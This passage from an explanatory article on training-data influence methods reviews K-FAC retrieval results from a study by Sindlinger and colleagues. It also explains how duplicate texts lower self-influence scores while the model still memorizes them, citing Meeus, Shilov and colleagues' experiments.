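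Most of the other high-scoring sentences contained something that accompanies the property. For "The boy hurt himself", a typical one would be "the boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalization for these fragments, because it gives a lot of weight to a single mention in a very short text.

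Even the sentences that had the property often closely matched the query's wording. Of those K-FAC retrieved for reflexives, 96% contained the same reflexive as the query. A sentence's high score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a general rule from it.

A sentence that mentions only Paris isn't necessarily a false positive. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the sentences with both names only partly prevented models from learning a fact. But they didn't remove the retrieved sentences and retrain, so their experiment can't show whether sentences with only one name matter. The grammar study included that test and found that sentences without the phenomenon can matter a great deal.

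Chance may also have affected the choice of queries. The Wikipedia model lost 261 facts after filtering, but it also gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Filtering itself explains some gains. For example, removing sentences about Warsaw can lead the model to correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains may be random differences between two runs that saw the data in different orders. If so, some of the 261 losses are random too, and the filtered sentences may not have mattered for those facts. By contrast, quantifiers after "there", where the methods did best, had 69 losses and only one gain. The researchers used a single seed, and repeating both trainings with other seeds would show which losses the filtering caused.

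### When copies hide what a model learned

A dataset may contain more duplicates than its description suggests. Common Corpus has a negligible number according to its creators, but when Sindlinger and colleagues removed exact repeats from their sample, the number of sentences fell from 341 million to 163 million.

Under leave-one-out, each of two identical texts has a self-influence of 0, even though the model has learned their content. Training on random halves of the data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the loss on a text is 3 if the model has never trained on it and 1 if it has trained on at least one copy. A random half that excludes one copy still includes the other about half the time, so the average loss without the first copy is about 2, and its estimated self-influence is about 1 instead of the 2 it would be without a duplicate.

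With c copies in the full dataset, adding one to a random half matters only if all the others happen to be missing:

self-influence = 2 × (1/2)ᶜ⁻¹

The self-influence is 2 for a single copy of a text, 1 for two copies and 0.125 for five, so the text that the models learn most reliably gets the lowest score. But each of the five copies has the same effect on the loss, so the cross-influences show a group of five equal values, even though the self-influence alone looks harmless.

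In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their dataset contained 1,000 unique question-and-answer texts and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group had one original answer and four versions of it with one token replaced. They fine-tuned 1,000 models, each on a random half of the 1,500 texts, and computed the influence of every text on every other.

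The *Top-1 Influence Margin*, the largest influence on a text divided by the second largest, described each text's influences. A fine-tuned model also answered each question, and BLEU, a score for overlapping text, measured how closely its answer matched the original.

| | Unique texts | Texts with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Top-1 Influence Margin | 9.1 | 1.3 |

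Self-influence was about three times lower for the texts with near-duplicates, but the model reproduced their answers about five times as well, as expected after seeing five versions of each. A privacy audit based on self-influence would have ranked these texts as safer. The score fell less than in the example with identical copies, probably because each version still had one unique token.

Meeus and colleagues also used the margin to find natural near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. They trained 1,000 networks on a sample of 20,000 images and looked for small margins among images with above-median self-influence. The image with the smallest margin had a self-influence of 0.6680, while a near-duplicate in the training set had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The five images with the next smallest margins had near-duplicates too.

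Few engineers can train 1,000 models to find duplicates. Before computing any scores, an engineer can instead search for exact copies with hashes and near-copies with embeddings, which takes much less computation. The engineer can then treat each set of copies as one example and remove or keep the whole set. Without that search, a self-influence near zero can't rule out that the model memorized the text.
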